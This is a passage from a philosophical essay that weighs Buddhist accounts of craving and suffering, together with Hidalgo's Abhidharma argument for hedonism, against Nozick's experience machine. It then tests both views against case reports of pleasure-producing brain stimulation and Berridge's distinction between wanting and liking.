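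A perfect machine for the leper would keep the embers at the temperature he liked best and stop his sores from getting worse, and he might be delighted with it. The cured man would still fight to stay away from it, and the Buddha treats him as the better judge because he has been both sick and well.

The cured man's example doesn't show what the embers are worth to a man who still itches, because without an itch to relieve, they can only hurt him. Māgaṇḍiya himself remarks that people who are ill have a use for medicine. If nobody could cure Ruth's craving, the story would give a doctor some reason to let her keep the pleasures that relieve it.

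### A verdict on the whole system

Conditioned suffering is puzzling because it applies even to neutral feelings, which do not hurt. Harris starts from the Buddha's first sermon, which lists eight forms of suffering. The last is "the five aggregates subject to clinging", meaning the bodily and mental processes that make up an unawakened person. The fourth-century CE philosopher Asaṅga identified this item with conditioned suffering. Harris reads conditioned suffering as a fault in the whole system in which a feeling arises, whereas the suffering of change is a fault in individual pleasures.

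Harris gives the example of a friend who won't leave an abusive partner. You could remind her how terrible the attacks were, which is plain pain. You could add that every happy spell ends in another attack, which is the suffering of change. If she replies that the good days outweigh the bad, you could say that she can't really enjoy the good days either, because she is anxious about when the violence will return. This last point resembles conditioned suffering, because the fault lies in the relationship that the good days are part of.

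Buddhist philosophers give two main reasons for judging ordinary life so severely. First, every experience depends on a vast web of causes that nobody controls, so pain could replace it at any moment. Harris compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you. Second, each experience helps to cause later ones, and in a mind full of craving and ignorance, even a harmless moment may help to ripen what Asaṅga calls seeds of anger, jealousy and more craving.

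If the machine cannot fail, Ruth is more like an employee with a contract for life. Her contentment still depends on the machine, but we all depend on oxygen, and that does us no harm as long as the supply lasts. Harris also describes a free-floating anxiety about existence. That does not support the Buddhist objection, because anxiety is an experience and the machine controls Ruth's experiences.

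The seeds are harder to dismiss. Ruth is no less greedy or quick to anger in the tank than she was before, but she no longer meets anything that provokes her. The seeds can ripen later if she is reborn. Otherwise they may never ripen, and a critic of the tank has to say that merely being someone who would be furious if her programme stopped is bad for her. That claim about her character is close to Nozick's point that we want to be a certain kind of person.

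Conditioned suffering still adds something even if the machine never fails, because it points to what the pleasure keeps Ruth from doing. Harris imagines a miserable job whose high salary supports his children and his charities. On the Buddhist view, the salary makes things worse because it probably means he will never leave. Ruth's pleasures would keep her from leaving in the same way.

The prince does leave, because his father's palace is imperfect. Johnston notes that the poet's word for the prince's distress is a religious term for the first step towards conversion, when something disturbs a person enough that they question how they live. Ruth would never meet the old man on the road in a perfect machine, so the better the machine worked, the less likely she would be to look for anything else.

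That counts against the machine only if there is something better to find, and the Buddha claims there is. Framarin and Harris quote him saying that he can sit still in meditation for seven days and nights and enjoy more pleasure than the king of Magadha. He adds that this pleasure does not stimulate craving.

### Can Ruth suffer without noticing?

The subject-related complaint implies that something is wrong with Ruth's experience even while she is enjoying herself. Harris thinks this might even count as a "subtle pain". But if we asked Ruth, she would say she had never felt better. Māgaṇḍiya likewise rubs his limbs and tells the Buddha that he is happy and nothing afflicts him. One could object that suffering is a feeling, and that nobody can have a feeling without noticing it.

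This objection fails because a person can have a feeling without paying attention to it. People often hear a refrigerator for an hour and notice the hum only when it stops. Someone may realize only during a massage that her shoulders have been tense all day. If Ruth feels dissatisfied without noticing it, her dissatisfaction is still part of how her life feels, and a mental-state theorist should count it.

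In both examples, however, people notice the feeling when it goes away. A perfect machine never takes Ruth's craving away, so she has nothing to compare it with. Her friends and the machine's provider would also find it hard to check whether she still craves.

The Buddha answers Māgaṇḍiya with the story of a man, blind from birth, who proudly wears an oil-stained rag because someone has told him it is a clean white cloth. When a doctor gives him his sight, he realises that he was deceived. In the same way, the Buddha says, Māgaṇḍiya cannot yet see what he lacks. But anyone, including a cult leader, could give this answer to a happy person, so a Buddhist needs some evidence besides Ruth's disagreement.

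Her behaviour might provide it. We could check whether she can sit quietly with nothing new to look at, whether she starts choosing her next experience before the present one is over, and whether a short delay makes her angry. If she passed such tests for years, it would be stubborn to insist that she was suffering.

A Buddhist could say instead that dukkha need not be a feeling. A mind could have a defect without symptoms, just as an artery can be blocked without symptoms. This makes unnoticed dukkha easy to accept, but on a mental-state theory, a defect that never affects how Ruth's life feels cannot matter. The Buddhist would then have to explain, as Nozick does, why something other than her experience is good or bad for her. It is better to say that Ruth feels the dissatisfaction without attending to it, though this needs evidence.

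### Is the leper's pleasure bad in itself?

In his 2014 article, Harris says firmly that the leper's pleasure is itself a kind of suffering. He thinks it a misreading to call the pleasure good in itself but outweighed by the infection. Seven years later, however, Framarin and Harris consider it plausible to hold, as a hedonist would, that pleasure is good in itself but often not worth pursuing. They point out that many Buddhist passages, including the one about fire and firewood, criticise pleasure for its effects, because it stimulates craving. Śāntideva's comparison of sensual desires to honey on a razor's edge fits this view too, since there is nothing wrong with the honey itself.

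The leper's story supports both readings. The fire has the effect of making his sores worse, but the Buddha also gets Māgaṇḍiya to agree that it was painful even while the leper enjoyed it.

The difference between these readings matters if the machine is perfect. If the leper's pleasure is bad only because it spreads the infection, a machine that stops the infection removes the objection. Similarly, if Ruth's growing craving is bad only because it leads to frustration, a machine that never frustrates her makes the craving harmless.

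The Buddhist can therefore object to a perfect machine only if something is wrong with the pleasure apart from its effects. But the leper does enjoy the heat, and it is hard to believe that his enjoyment is really pain.

It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that the heat is good for the leper compared with the itch, but that he would be better off with neither. Likewise, when Ruth gets something she craves, it relieves the discomfort that came with the craving. However many such pleasures she has, she may be no better off than if she had never had the cravings.

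Some pleasures do not seem to relieve a craving. Ruth may enjoy the smell of bread without having been hungry, and Harris accepts that an evening at the theatre does not obviously stir up the lust that Buddhist texts warn about. But a machine that gives Ruth what she requests would mostly supply things she already wanted, and even Nozick's random device only picks from experiences she has chosen.

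### Does craving want something impossible?

Harris traces both complaints about pleasure to ignorance, which makes us look for lasting satisfaction in things that pass. In ordinary life the disappointment comes slowly, as beauty fades. But many Buddhist philosophers held that everything falls apart as soon as it comes into existence. On their view, the lasting thing Ruth craves is missing at every moment, so her craving goes unsatisfied even while she enjoys herself. Harris calls the suffering of change "nested" because small dissatisfactions occur throughout a pleasure and an obvious one comes at the end.

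Few people outside Buddhism believe that apples exist only for an instant. Harris notes that even within Buddhism, only advanced meditators can observe this directly, and everyone else has to infer it. Without this doctrine, Ruth may not want anything impossible. She wants an apple after lunch, gets one and is content until dinner.

A Buddhist can use psychology to defend the weaker claim that people overestimate how long satisfaction will last. They often expect a promotion or a new house to satisfy them for good, and are soon restless again. Experiments can test this claim, but it may be more true of some people and desires than others, so it doesn't follow that every craving must fail.

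The weaker claim also becomes less convincing as the machine improves. Ruth's wish for a beauty that never fades cannot come true outside the tank, but inside it the beauty can last as long as she does. A Buddhist can criticise the king's palace with little more than the fact that people grow old, but needs the doctrine that things last only an instant, or a substitute for it, to criticise a perfect machine.

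The best replacement is the claim that feeling satisfied is a brief event, which one can accept while thinking that apples last for weeks. However many of these events the machine produces, Ruth is never permanently satisfied. A defender of the machine will answer that she may not have wanted permanent satisfaction, and that being satisfied repeatedly until she dies might be enough for her.

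## An Abhidharma argument that the tank is no worse than ordinary life

The Buddhist objection to the tank and Nozick's objection both give Ruth a reason to stay out, but the philosopher Javier Hidalgo argues that followers of the Abhidharma should reject Nozick's. He thinks they should hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that the other things Nozick wants are no easier to get outside the tank than inside it.

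### What exists, according to the Abhidharma

Abhidharma thinkers were early Buddhist scholastics who tried to turn the Buddha's teaching into a systematic account of the world. Most held that only dharmas ultimately exist. A dharma in this sense (the word can also mean the Buddha's teaching) is a single property at a particular place and time, such as the redness of one patch of an apple's skin. A dharma has no parts, and several schools add that it disappears almost as soon as it appears.

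The philosopher Vasubandhu offered a test for what ultimately exists. If you smash a pitcher, the idea of a pitcher no longer applies to anything. You can't smash water, but you can separate it in your mind into properties such as wetness, and then the idea of water no longer applies either. Pitchers and water therefore exist only conventionally, and so does everything else that has parts.

In *A Dilemma for Buddhist Reductionism*, Hidalgo explains one Buddhist argument for this view. A chariot can't be the same thing as its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. But it can't be something extra either, because its parts do everything it does. One could reply that the chariot may exist even so. In his paper on well-being, Hidalgo assumes the doctrine to see what follows from it.

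Ruth also has parts, a body and a stream of mental events, so strictly speaking there is no such person. It is still useful to talk about her. Hidalgo gives the example of telling a mechanic that his car's engine lights are on. The mechanic can then fix the car, which would never happen if Hidalgo tried to list the millions of dharmas involved. On his account, a statement is conventionally true if accepting it reliably leads to successful practice. It is ultimately true only if it fits the facts and does not assume that anything with parts exists.

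### The argument for hedonism

Hidalgo's argument runs as follows:

1. Only dharmas ultimately exist.
2. Something can be good in itself only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only dharmas can be good in themselves.
4. The only dharmas that could plausibly be good in themselves are pleasant feeling tones.
5. So pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

He thinks we would be arguing in a circle if we said that conventional things are good in themselves. He counts a practice as successful only if it makes people better off. For instance, "evil spirits cause disease" is conventionally false because people who believe it may spend their money on rites instead of vaccines. We therefore have to know what makes people better off before we can say which statements are conventionally true. If "friendship is good in itself" were only a conventional truth, we would need a theory of well-being to arrive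 at a theory of well-being.

This rules out most of what Western philosophers have proposed. Getting what one wants involves a person, a want and the thing wanted, so it has parts. Friendship needs two people, and knowledge and virtue are complicated states of one person. But feeling tone is a dharma since, according to Vasubandhu, the idea of sensation remains however far we analyse it.

Hidalgo argues that pleasant feeling tone is good by asking you to imagine a device in your brain that blocks all pleasure. You can still look after your children and pursue your projects, but nearly everyone would agree that the device is terrible for you. He finds no other dharma with as strong a claim to being good. Bare perception doesn't seem valuable, and volition seems only as good as what it aims at. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that pleasure is the only candidate.

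Someone might reply that the same pleasure is worth more in some combinations than in others. Feldman, for example, proposes that pleasure counts for more when a person takes it in something true. Hidalgo answers that a combination is a whole and that wholes do not exist.

Hidalgo also has to define pleasure without treating it as made of parts. He can't define it as a feeling that someone likes, because that would combine a feeling with an attitude. So pleasure has to be a quality of the feeling, which helps explain how an arahant could enjoy an apple without craving it. But Derek Parfit objected that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy do not feel alike. Hidalgo replies that there are many pleasant qualities, as there are many colours, and that we group them together because each is good for how it feels. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes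 his conclusion less informative. If pleasures are just the feelings that are good for how they feel, his conclusion depends entirely on the claim that only feelings can be good.

### Do Buddhist texts imply a theory of well-being?

Hidalgo claims that the ancient Buddhists' view of what exists supports hedonism, whether or not they noticed. He says they were not hedonists themselves, and that it would probably be anachronistic to credit them with any modern theory.

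One difficulty is that Abhidharma writers praise many dharmas besides pleasure. They call compassion and non-greed "wholesome" (kuśala), which could mean that these are good in themselves. Hidalgo answers that the word also covers things that are good only as a means, such as fear of wrongdoing, which seems valuable only because it keeps people from doing harm. His answer is more convincing for fear than for compassion. In his paper on reductionism, Hidalgo himself describes Abhidharma philosophers as holding that wholesome dharmas are good by their own nature, as a matter of ultimate truth. If they do hold this, the Abhidharma may support a short list of goods instead of hedonism. And if non-greed is on the list, Ruth lacks something good whenever she greedily enjoys the tank.

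Damien Keown defends a view of this kind. Harris reports him as holding that nibbāna is made up of virtuous states that are good in themselves. *Buddhist Ethics*, a University of Hong Kong textbook, also treats well-being as having more than one part, because nibbāna is the end of greed, hatred and delusion as well as of suffering. It adds that a person who has reached nibbāna in this life still keeps the precepts and observes duties to others, so her well-being does not consist only of states of mind. Harris doubts that praise for the virtues can settle the matter, because the writers who praised them may have valued them for preventing suffering.

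Christopher Gowans takes a more sceptical view in *Buddhist understandings of well-being* (2015). According to Hidalgo, Gowans thinks Buddhists had practical aims and felt little need for a philosophical account of well-being. Gowans also thinks their teaching is probably inconsistent with desire theories, though it fits most of the others. Framarin and Harris think it can fit desire theories too. They imagine two doctors, a hedonist and a desire theorist, discussing how to relieve a patient's pain. The doctors would say much the same things, because they disagree only about why pain is bad, and the patient doesn't need them to settle that. Buddhist texts often compare the Buddha to a doctor, and perhaps their writers saw no need to go deeper either.

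None of this refutes Hidalgo, since people can leave a question open while holding beliefs that imply an answer. The final nibbāna that follows an awakened person's death is a bigger problem for him. Framarin and Harris note that all feeling tone, including pleasant feeling tone, ceases there. If pleasure is the only good, the goal of the Buddhist path contains nothing good, and meditating pleasantly for ever would be better than reaching it.

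A Buddhist hedonist could say that final nibbāna is worth reaching because it ends pain. Framarin and Harris mention a lopsided form of hedonism on which pain makes a life worse but pleasure does not make it better. This view fits the Buddhist goal well, but it removes most of the tank's appeal. The tank would be good for Ruth only because it keeps her out of pain, and a dreamless sleep would do that just as well.

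### The reply to Nozick

If Hidalgo is right about hedonism, he then has to answer Nozick, whom he reads as saying that the tank frustrates our wishes to act, to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with reality, while life outside may fulfil them. Hidalgo replies that life outside can't fulfil them either.

Hidalgo argues that when Ruth wishes to write a novel, she wants a lasting "I" to be its author, and when she wishes to be kind, she wants the same "I" to have the quality of kindness. But there is no such "I" inside or outside the tank. He compares her to someone who wants the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees. That person will be disappointed wherever they live, so the wish gives them no reason to live in one place rather than another. He adds that a theory of well-being should ignore desires that depend on false beliefs.

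Hidalgo concludes that entering the tank would not worsen Ruth's contact with reality. Outside the tank, she believes she sees lasting buildings, furniture and people. By the standards of the Abhidharma she is wrong, because she is imposing these ideas on a stream of momentary dharmas. She can discover the truth through introspection and philosophical argument, but she can also do both in the tank.

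This reply addresses the argument from what people want, but it doesn't directly answer Crisp and Lin, who compare a real life with one that feels the same in the machine and ask which is better. To answer them, Hidalgo has to rely on his argument for hedonism and say that the two lives are equally good, however strongly we feel otherwise.

### Two ways of being out of touch with reality

The reply conflates two kinds of mistake. Suppose Ruth is in the tank and believes she is in Lisbon, signing copies of her novel. She is wrong about where she is and what she has done, which is the loss of reality that concerns Nozick. If she were really in Lisbon signing her novel, she would be right about both. But she might still be ignorant in the Buddhist sense, believing that the novel will satisfy her for good and that there is a lasting Ruth for it to satisfy.

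A person can be ignorant in the Buddha's sense without being mistaken about her surroundings, and vice versa. On the Buddhist view, nearly everyone outside the tank is ignorant about permanence, self and satisfaction, though most of them know where they are. Now imagine that someone puts a sleeping arahant into a tank, where she seems to wake up and teach a class of nuns. She wrongly believes that the nuns exist, but she doesn't expect the class to last or to satisfy her, or think that it belongs to a self. She is not ignorant in the Buddha's sense, because she can understand suffering and how to end it without knowing where she is.

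Hidalgo's reply therefore works best against Nozick's 1974 complaint that the tank cuts us off from anything deeper than a man-made world. If the deepest reality is a stream of dharmas, Ruth can find it in the tank as well as in Lisbon. The reply works much less well against Nozick's 1989 objection, because there he wanted our beliefs and emotions to be about what is actually outside us. Being wrong about the ultimate nature of things does not make Ruth equally wrong about everything else. Someone who thinks that the sun goes round the earth can still know when it will get light, which a person locked in a cellar with a broken clock may not know even if they are just as wrong about the sun.

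An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle makes a more cautious claim than Hidalgo does. It accepts that we already live in a kind of simulation generated by our own minds, but calls a digital one "morally different, but not entirely so". In the essay's example, many people share a digital world, so they still interact with others as real as themselves. Ruth would be alone in Nozick's tank, so the moral difference from ordinary life is greater there.

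### Useful fictions and real friends

A Buddhist could also object that Ruth exists conventionally, and that a conventional Ruth can really write a novel if she stays out of the tank. Hidalgo replies that calling Ruth conventionally real only means that it is useful to think of her as a person, and she can think of herself as one in the tank. Nozick wanted her to be an author, not merely to think she was one, so a useful fiction would not satisfy him.

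But conventional truth is probably not just usefulness. In the tank, Ruth's belief that she has a friend makes her happier and never gets her into trouble. If usefulness were enough, it would be conventionally true that she has a friend, even though nobody is there. Hidalgo could reply that a belief has to be useful to people in general, and that beliefs like Ruth's are not. But Nozick lets everyone plug in, and if everyone did, such beliefs would be useful to people in general.

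It makes more sense to say that the dharmas themselves make "Ruth has a friend" conventionally true. Another stream of mental events includes affection for Ruth and memories of her. Believing in the friend is useful because these events may lead to a visit when Ruth is ill. And if conventional truth does not depend on what makes people better off, it is not circular to say that friendship is conventionally good in itself.

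Hidalgo doubts that a different account of conventional truth would help. He argues that a belief about what is worth having can't be justified by its own usefulness, much as you can't show someone that they have reasons to play tennis by saying that believing it would make them play. That seems right, but it is an objection to the usefulness account itself. He also discusses the point that even if water does not ultimately exist, the properties that make it up still quench thirst. Similarly, if friends do not ultimately exist, the events that make up a friend still occur outside the tank and not in it.

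Not every wish to act depends on believing in a lasting self, either. Framarin and Harris discuss the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who says that the Buddha acts out of compassion, and that this compassion does not come from mistaking anything for a self or for something permanent. A compassionate person wants others to stop suffering, and she would not get what she wanted if she only seemed to help them. So at least one wish for real action is compatible with the doctrine of no-self. Ruth could have this kind of wish to help her sister, though her wish to be a famous author may depend more on believing in a self.

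Buddhists have a better reply to Nozick's claim that someone in the tank is no particular kind of person. According to *Buddhist Ethics*, the Buddha defined karma as intention, so treading on an ant is bad only if it is deliberate. On this view, if the tank leaves Ruth free to choose, her attempt to save the imaginary drowning child is a good deed. Her choices can make her kinder or greedier, just as they can outside the tank.

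The doctrine of no-self also makes it harder to say that the tank is good for Ruth. Well-being has to belong to somebody, and on Hidalgo's premises there is ultimately nobody. Hidalgo's other paper sets out an argument from Śāntideva that if persons are unreal, my pain is no more important than yours, and there is reason to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. On this view, there is no ultimate reason to give Ruth's pleasures special weight, and she should stay out of the tank if she could relieve enough suffering by doing so.

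### Could Ruth see through the tank?

Hidalgo is right that Ruth's experiences in the tank come and go, as they do outside. But Nozick's machine makes people both think and feel that they are writing a novel. If it controls Ruth's thoughts, it could make her feel that she has understood impermanence when she hasn't. She can investigate her experience only if the machine doesn't control her judgement.

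Even then, like the prince in a perfect palace, she would have little reason to start practicing. The Tricycle essay describes hypothetical beings whose technology has permanently altered their brains to help satisfy their desires, and suggests they may be unable to pursue freedom from craving. It cites the Buddha's teaching that a human birth is better for practice than a divine one.

Ruth could choose a simulated monastery with bad food and a strict teacher. But to choose it, she would already have to want freedom from craving more than the other experiences the machine offers. So insight remains possible in the tank, as Hidalgo says, but a Buddhist still has reason to distrust it, whether or not Ruth is deceived about where she is.

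### If pleasure is the only good

Hedonism weakens the Buddhist objection as well as Nozick's. Hidalgo reads Buddhist warnings about pleasure as warnings about its effects, and a perfect machine would prevent the harmful ones. A Buddhist hedonist could still appeal to unnoticed suffering or to the greater pleasure of meditation, but a better machine might remove that suffering and provide that pleasure.

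Hidalgo's argument therefore helps a Buddhist critic of the tank less than it seems to. It removes a rival objection but leaves the critic with no objection to harmless craving. For that, the critic has to hold that freedom from craving is good in itself, or that Ruth's pleasures are worth less than they seem.

### Can a Buddhist add Nozick's objection?

A Buddhist who thinks that craving is bad for Ruth may also want to say that being wrong about her friend is bad for her. Whether the Buddhist can say this depends on which theory of well-being they accept. Hidalgo's hedonism rules it out, because Ruth's false belief would matter only if it affected her pleasure or pain. But a Buddhist could say it if they agreed with *Buddhist Ethics* that well-being involves duties to other people, since Ruth can't fulfil those duties where there is nobody else. On Harris's reading, the texts don't determine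 which theory a Buddhist should accept.

Even then, she can accept only part of what Nozick says. She can object that nobody in the tank knows Ruth, and that Ruth's decisions there cannot help anyone. But she doesn't believe in a lasting self, so she can't object that the tank keeps one from its achievements. She also won't agree with everything Ruth wants from reality. Ruth may want to have really written the novel so that she can be proud of it for the rest of her life. Nozick would count her real authorship as a reason to stay out of the tank, while the Buddhist would warn her that the pride will not satisfy her either.

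## Brain stimulation: pleasure without a simulated world

Hidalgo and Nozick disagree about how much contact with reality ordinary life provides. Their disagreement matters less if an electrode makes Ruth feel good while she sits in her own kitchen with a real friend. Surgeons have implanted such electrodes in people, so we can compare both objections with what happened to these patients. But there were few of them, most were very ill, and doctors tend to publish the strangest cases.

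### Rats and the first patients

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain loose in an open field. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how he used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last burst. He then tested the effect in a Skinner box, a cage where an animal can press a lever for a reward, usually food. Here the lever switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that the current alone worked as a reward. When researchers later sampled 76 points in rats' brains, the animals worked for stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11.

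Positive reinforcement means only that an animal repeats whatever action brought the current. This doesn't show that the rat enjoys the current, and the rat can't tell us whether it does.

Some human patients gave odd answers when asked how brain stimulation felt. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep suddenly. For seventeen weeks the man had a small device that let him stimulate several points in his brain by pressing buttons, and it counted the presses for each point. He pressed most often for a point in the septal region, deep in the frontal lobes. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one.

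Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, reported on two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). He concluded that patients will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath is better known for a later patient, B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy who had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression. B-19 was gay, and Heath tried to use the stimulation to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* treats this as a disturbing episode in psychiatry. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) lists pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation among the effects. In one three-hour session B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times, and he protested vigorously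 when the experimenters disconnected him. But he was depressed and his doctors wanted to change his sexuality, which made it hard for him to give an independent account of what he felt.

### The woman who controlled her own current

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had treated her chronic pain by implanting an electrode in her right thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays sensation. They gave her a device to adjust the current herself, and she soon found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

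Over the next two years she came to use the device all day at times, according to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She neglected her family, stopped washing and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but she soon demanded it back each time. She had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and eventually did almost nothing but use the device. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the stimulation also disturbed her heart rhythm several times, and she went to a hospital only because her family pressed her to.

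Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. They also found that the current increased glucose use in both halves of the brain, although the electrode was only on one side. The stimulation evidently did more than produce a single feeling, so we can't assume that pleasure alone kept the patient using the dial.

This woman knew that the feelings came from an electrode and knew what was happening to her family. If she had been in Nozick's tank, we might have blamed her neglect of them on the illusion.

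### A request to be a little happier

The most useful case for comparing the two objections is that of a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had helped. When the device's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

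Nautilus reports ratings of about 2 for his well-being and 8 for his anxiety at one volt, and 3 and 6 at two volts. At four volts, his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. He smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five volts, he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two of them settled on three volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both.

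The next day he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that people should leave room for their moods to go up and down so that they can experience good events as good. The man accepted this and went home, but soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

Synofzik discussed the case with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in a 2012 article, *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, including healthy people. They objected to doing it now on practical grounds, because nobody had shown that it benefits people, it could harm them severely, and it was expensive. They also said that doctors need not raise a setting beyond what treatment requires just because a patient asks, since patients don't choose the settings on a heart pacemaker.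 The comparison is weak, as Nautilus points out, because few patients understand heart rhythms but everyone knows something about their own mood.

Synofzik's advice to the patient resembles Nozick's view that important emotions should fit the facts. If the man were at 10 whatever happened, he would be as happy about a delayed train as about a friend's recovery. But three volts also changed how he felt about everything, and nobody thinks he should have gone back to an anxiety of 8 because he was born with it. Nozick's view therefore counts against a setting that makes his moods insensitive to events, but it doesn't determine how happy he should be on an ordinary day.

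### Depression: removing pain or restoring pleasure

Doctors who treat depression with electrodes disagree about what the current should do. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of the treatment in 2005. They stimulated area 25, a small part of the cortex that is active when people think of something sad. Their first patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring, and it vanished when they turned the current off. Mayberg says that the lasting improvement comes gradually and is unrelated to euphoria. She thinks the current removes something that was holding the patient back.

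Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure. He and the surgeon Volker Coenen stimulate part of the reward system, partly because people need desire to pursue any goal. Mayberg warned that doctors who do this will end up with patients who "demand more and more current". Schlaepfer replied that he had never seen hypomania, an abnormally excited mood, in the patients he and Coenen stimulated there. The worst effect of too high a setting was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

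Stimulating other parts of the brain can have worse side effects. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became hypomanic and hypersexual when his doctors stimulated one such area to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder. These symptoms worsened at three volts or more and subsided at one.

Researchers still don't know how well stimulation works against depression. In early studies without a placebo group, 12 of 20 patients responded after six months of stimulation near area 25, and 5 of 10 after a year of stimulation in the nucleus accumbens. But Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017), in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, compared real with sham stimulation near area 25 in 90 patients. After six months, 20% of patients receiving real stimulation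 and 17% of those receiving sham stimulation had responded, which is no meaningful difference. Researchers have since tried to place the electrodes more precisely, and the manufacturer Abbott began another controlled trial in the United States in 2024. For now, stimulation cannot reliably make Ruth happy even if she is ill, and a healthy person would be taking the risks of brain surgery for an unknown benefit.

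One of Mayberg's patients is more interesting for the Buddhist objection than these figures. The woman, who had a past alcohol problem, went home after her operation and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric. The treatment had reduced her symptoms, but she was so preoccupied with the feeling she expected that she could do nothing else. Mayberg had to explain that there was nothing to wait for.

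### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull towards it. He uses this distinction to explain why some people press a button without seeming to enjoy it much. A smell or the sight of a lever can trigger wanting, even for something the person doesn't think is worth having. A smoker, for example, may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still find them harder to refuse.

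Berridge measures liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. In experiments with Terry Robinson, he destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward systems of rats. The rats no longer looked for food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food without showing more signs of enjoying it.

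In an experiment published in 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether electrical brain stimulation makes rats eat by making food more pleasant. They stimulated a part of the hypothalamus where current makes rats eat greedily, and where rats will also press a lever for more current. If the current made food more pleasant, the rats should have licked their lips more at the taste of sugar. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike.

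Berridge therefore doubts that the electrodes produced much pleasure. He and Morten Kringelbach note that the accounts of B-19 describe urges to press the button and to have sex, but rarely report him saying simply that it felt nice. Gizmodo raises the same doubt and calls the B-19 experiment one of the most famous muddles in psychology. The man with narcolepsy also fits Berridge's view, since he kept pressing the button for a climax he never reached.

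The doubt that B-19 felt pleasure goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Moan and Heath say that he reported pleasure as well as showing it, so Berridge has to suppose that they mistook his excitement for enjoyment. That is possible, given what they hoped to find, but nobody can now check by asking B-19.

Some other electrodes probably do produce pleasure. One woman felt "a very pleasant funny sensation of floating" when doctors stimulated part of her insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. The British Psychological Society, which describes her case, warns against concluding that this is the brain's pleasure centre, because many regions contribute to pleasure and motivation. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) reports smiling and euphoria in a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder during stimulation near the nucleus accumbens. A smile is the nearest human equivalent of a rat licking its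 lips, but current can also move the face directly, without causing pleasure. The German patient's rating of 10 and his own description are stronger evidence.

### Does pleasure feed craving?

The woman who wore a sore into her finger may not be the extreme example of pleasure feeding craving that she appears to be, though she resembles the leper at his pit of embers. If Berridge is right, the current may have produced her wanting directly. Her pleasure would then be a side effect of the stimulation rather than the cause of her craving.

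The German patient is better evidence about pleasure because his happiness at four volts is well documented. The next day his mood was normal, but he wanted to feel happier. The Buddhist account would lead us to expect this, but we would expect the same of anyone who had been miserable for years and had just learned that a dial could make him happy. He made only one polite request, which isn't craving. The nucleus accumbens is also involved in wanting as well as liking, so even in his case the current may have acted on both.

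Berridge's experiments better support another Buddhist claim, that enjoyment and craving are separable, as when an arahant enjoys an apple without craving it. The rats without dopamine seemed to enjoy sugar without wanting it, because they licked their lips when they tasted it. But the licking might be a reflex rather than a sign of pleasure, since we can't tell from a rat's face how sugar feels to it.

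The experiments also make it more plausible that a person can pursue something more and more eagerly without enjoying it more. If so, Ruth's growing demand for a pleasure would be poor evidence that it was good for her. A provider who judged a product's value by how often people came back for it could be making the same mistake as the scientists who took lever pressing as a sign of pleasure.

### Where taṇhā and wanting differ

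Taṇhā and Berridge's wanting are similar enough to be easily confused. Both differ from pleasure, can start before a person has thought about what she is doing, and can continue after she decides to resist. The woman who handed over her stimulator and then demanded it back would be an example of either.

But an animal without wanting, in Berridge's sense, doesn't get up to eat. An arahant still eats, so ending taṇhā cannot simply mean shutting down the dopamine system. The Buddhist aim must be to change how wanting works, or to remove one kind of it while keeping ordinary motivation.

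Taṇhā also includes the craving to be rid of something unpleasant, whereas Berridge developed his idea mainly to explain the attraction of rewards. This broader meaning helps Buddhists explain why people might press a button without enjoying it. Such cases seem to contradict the Buddhist texts, which say that craving depends on feeling. But feeling tone can be painful or neutral as well as pleasant, so perhaps the man with narcolepsy pressed the button to relieve the frustration of being almost there. That is plausible in his case, but if Buddhists explained every case this way, no observation could count against their claim, since a person always has some feeling.

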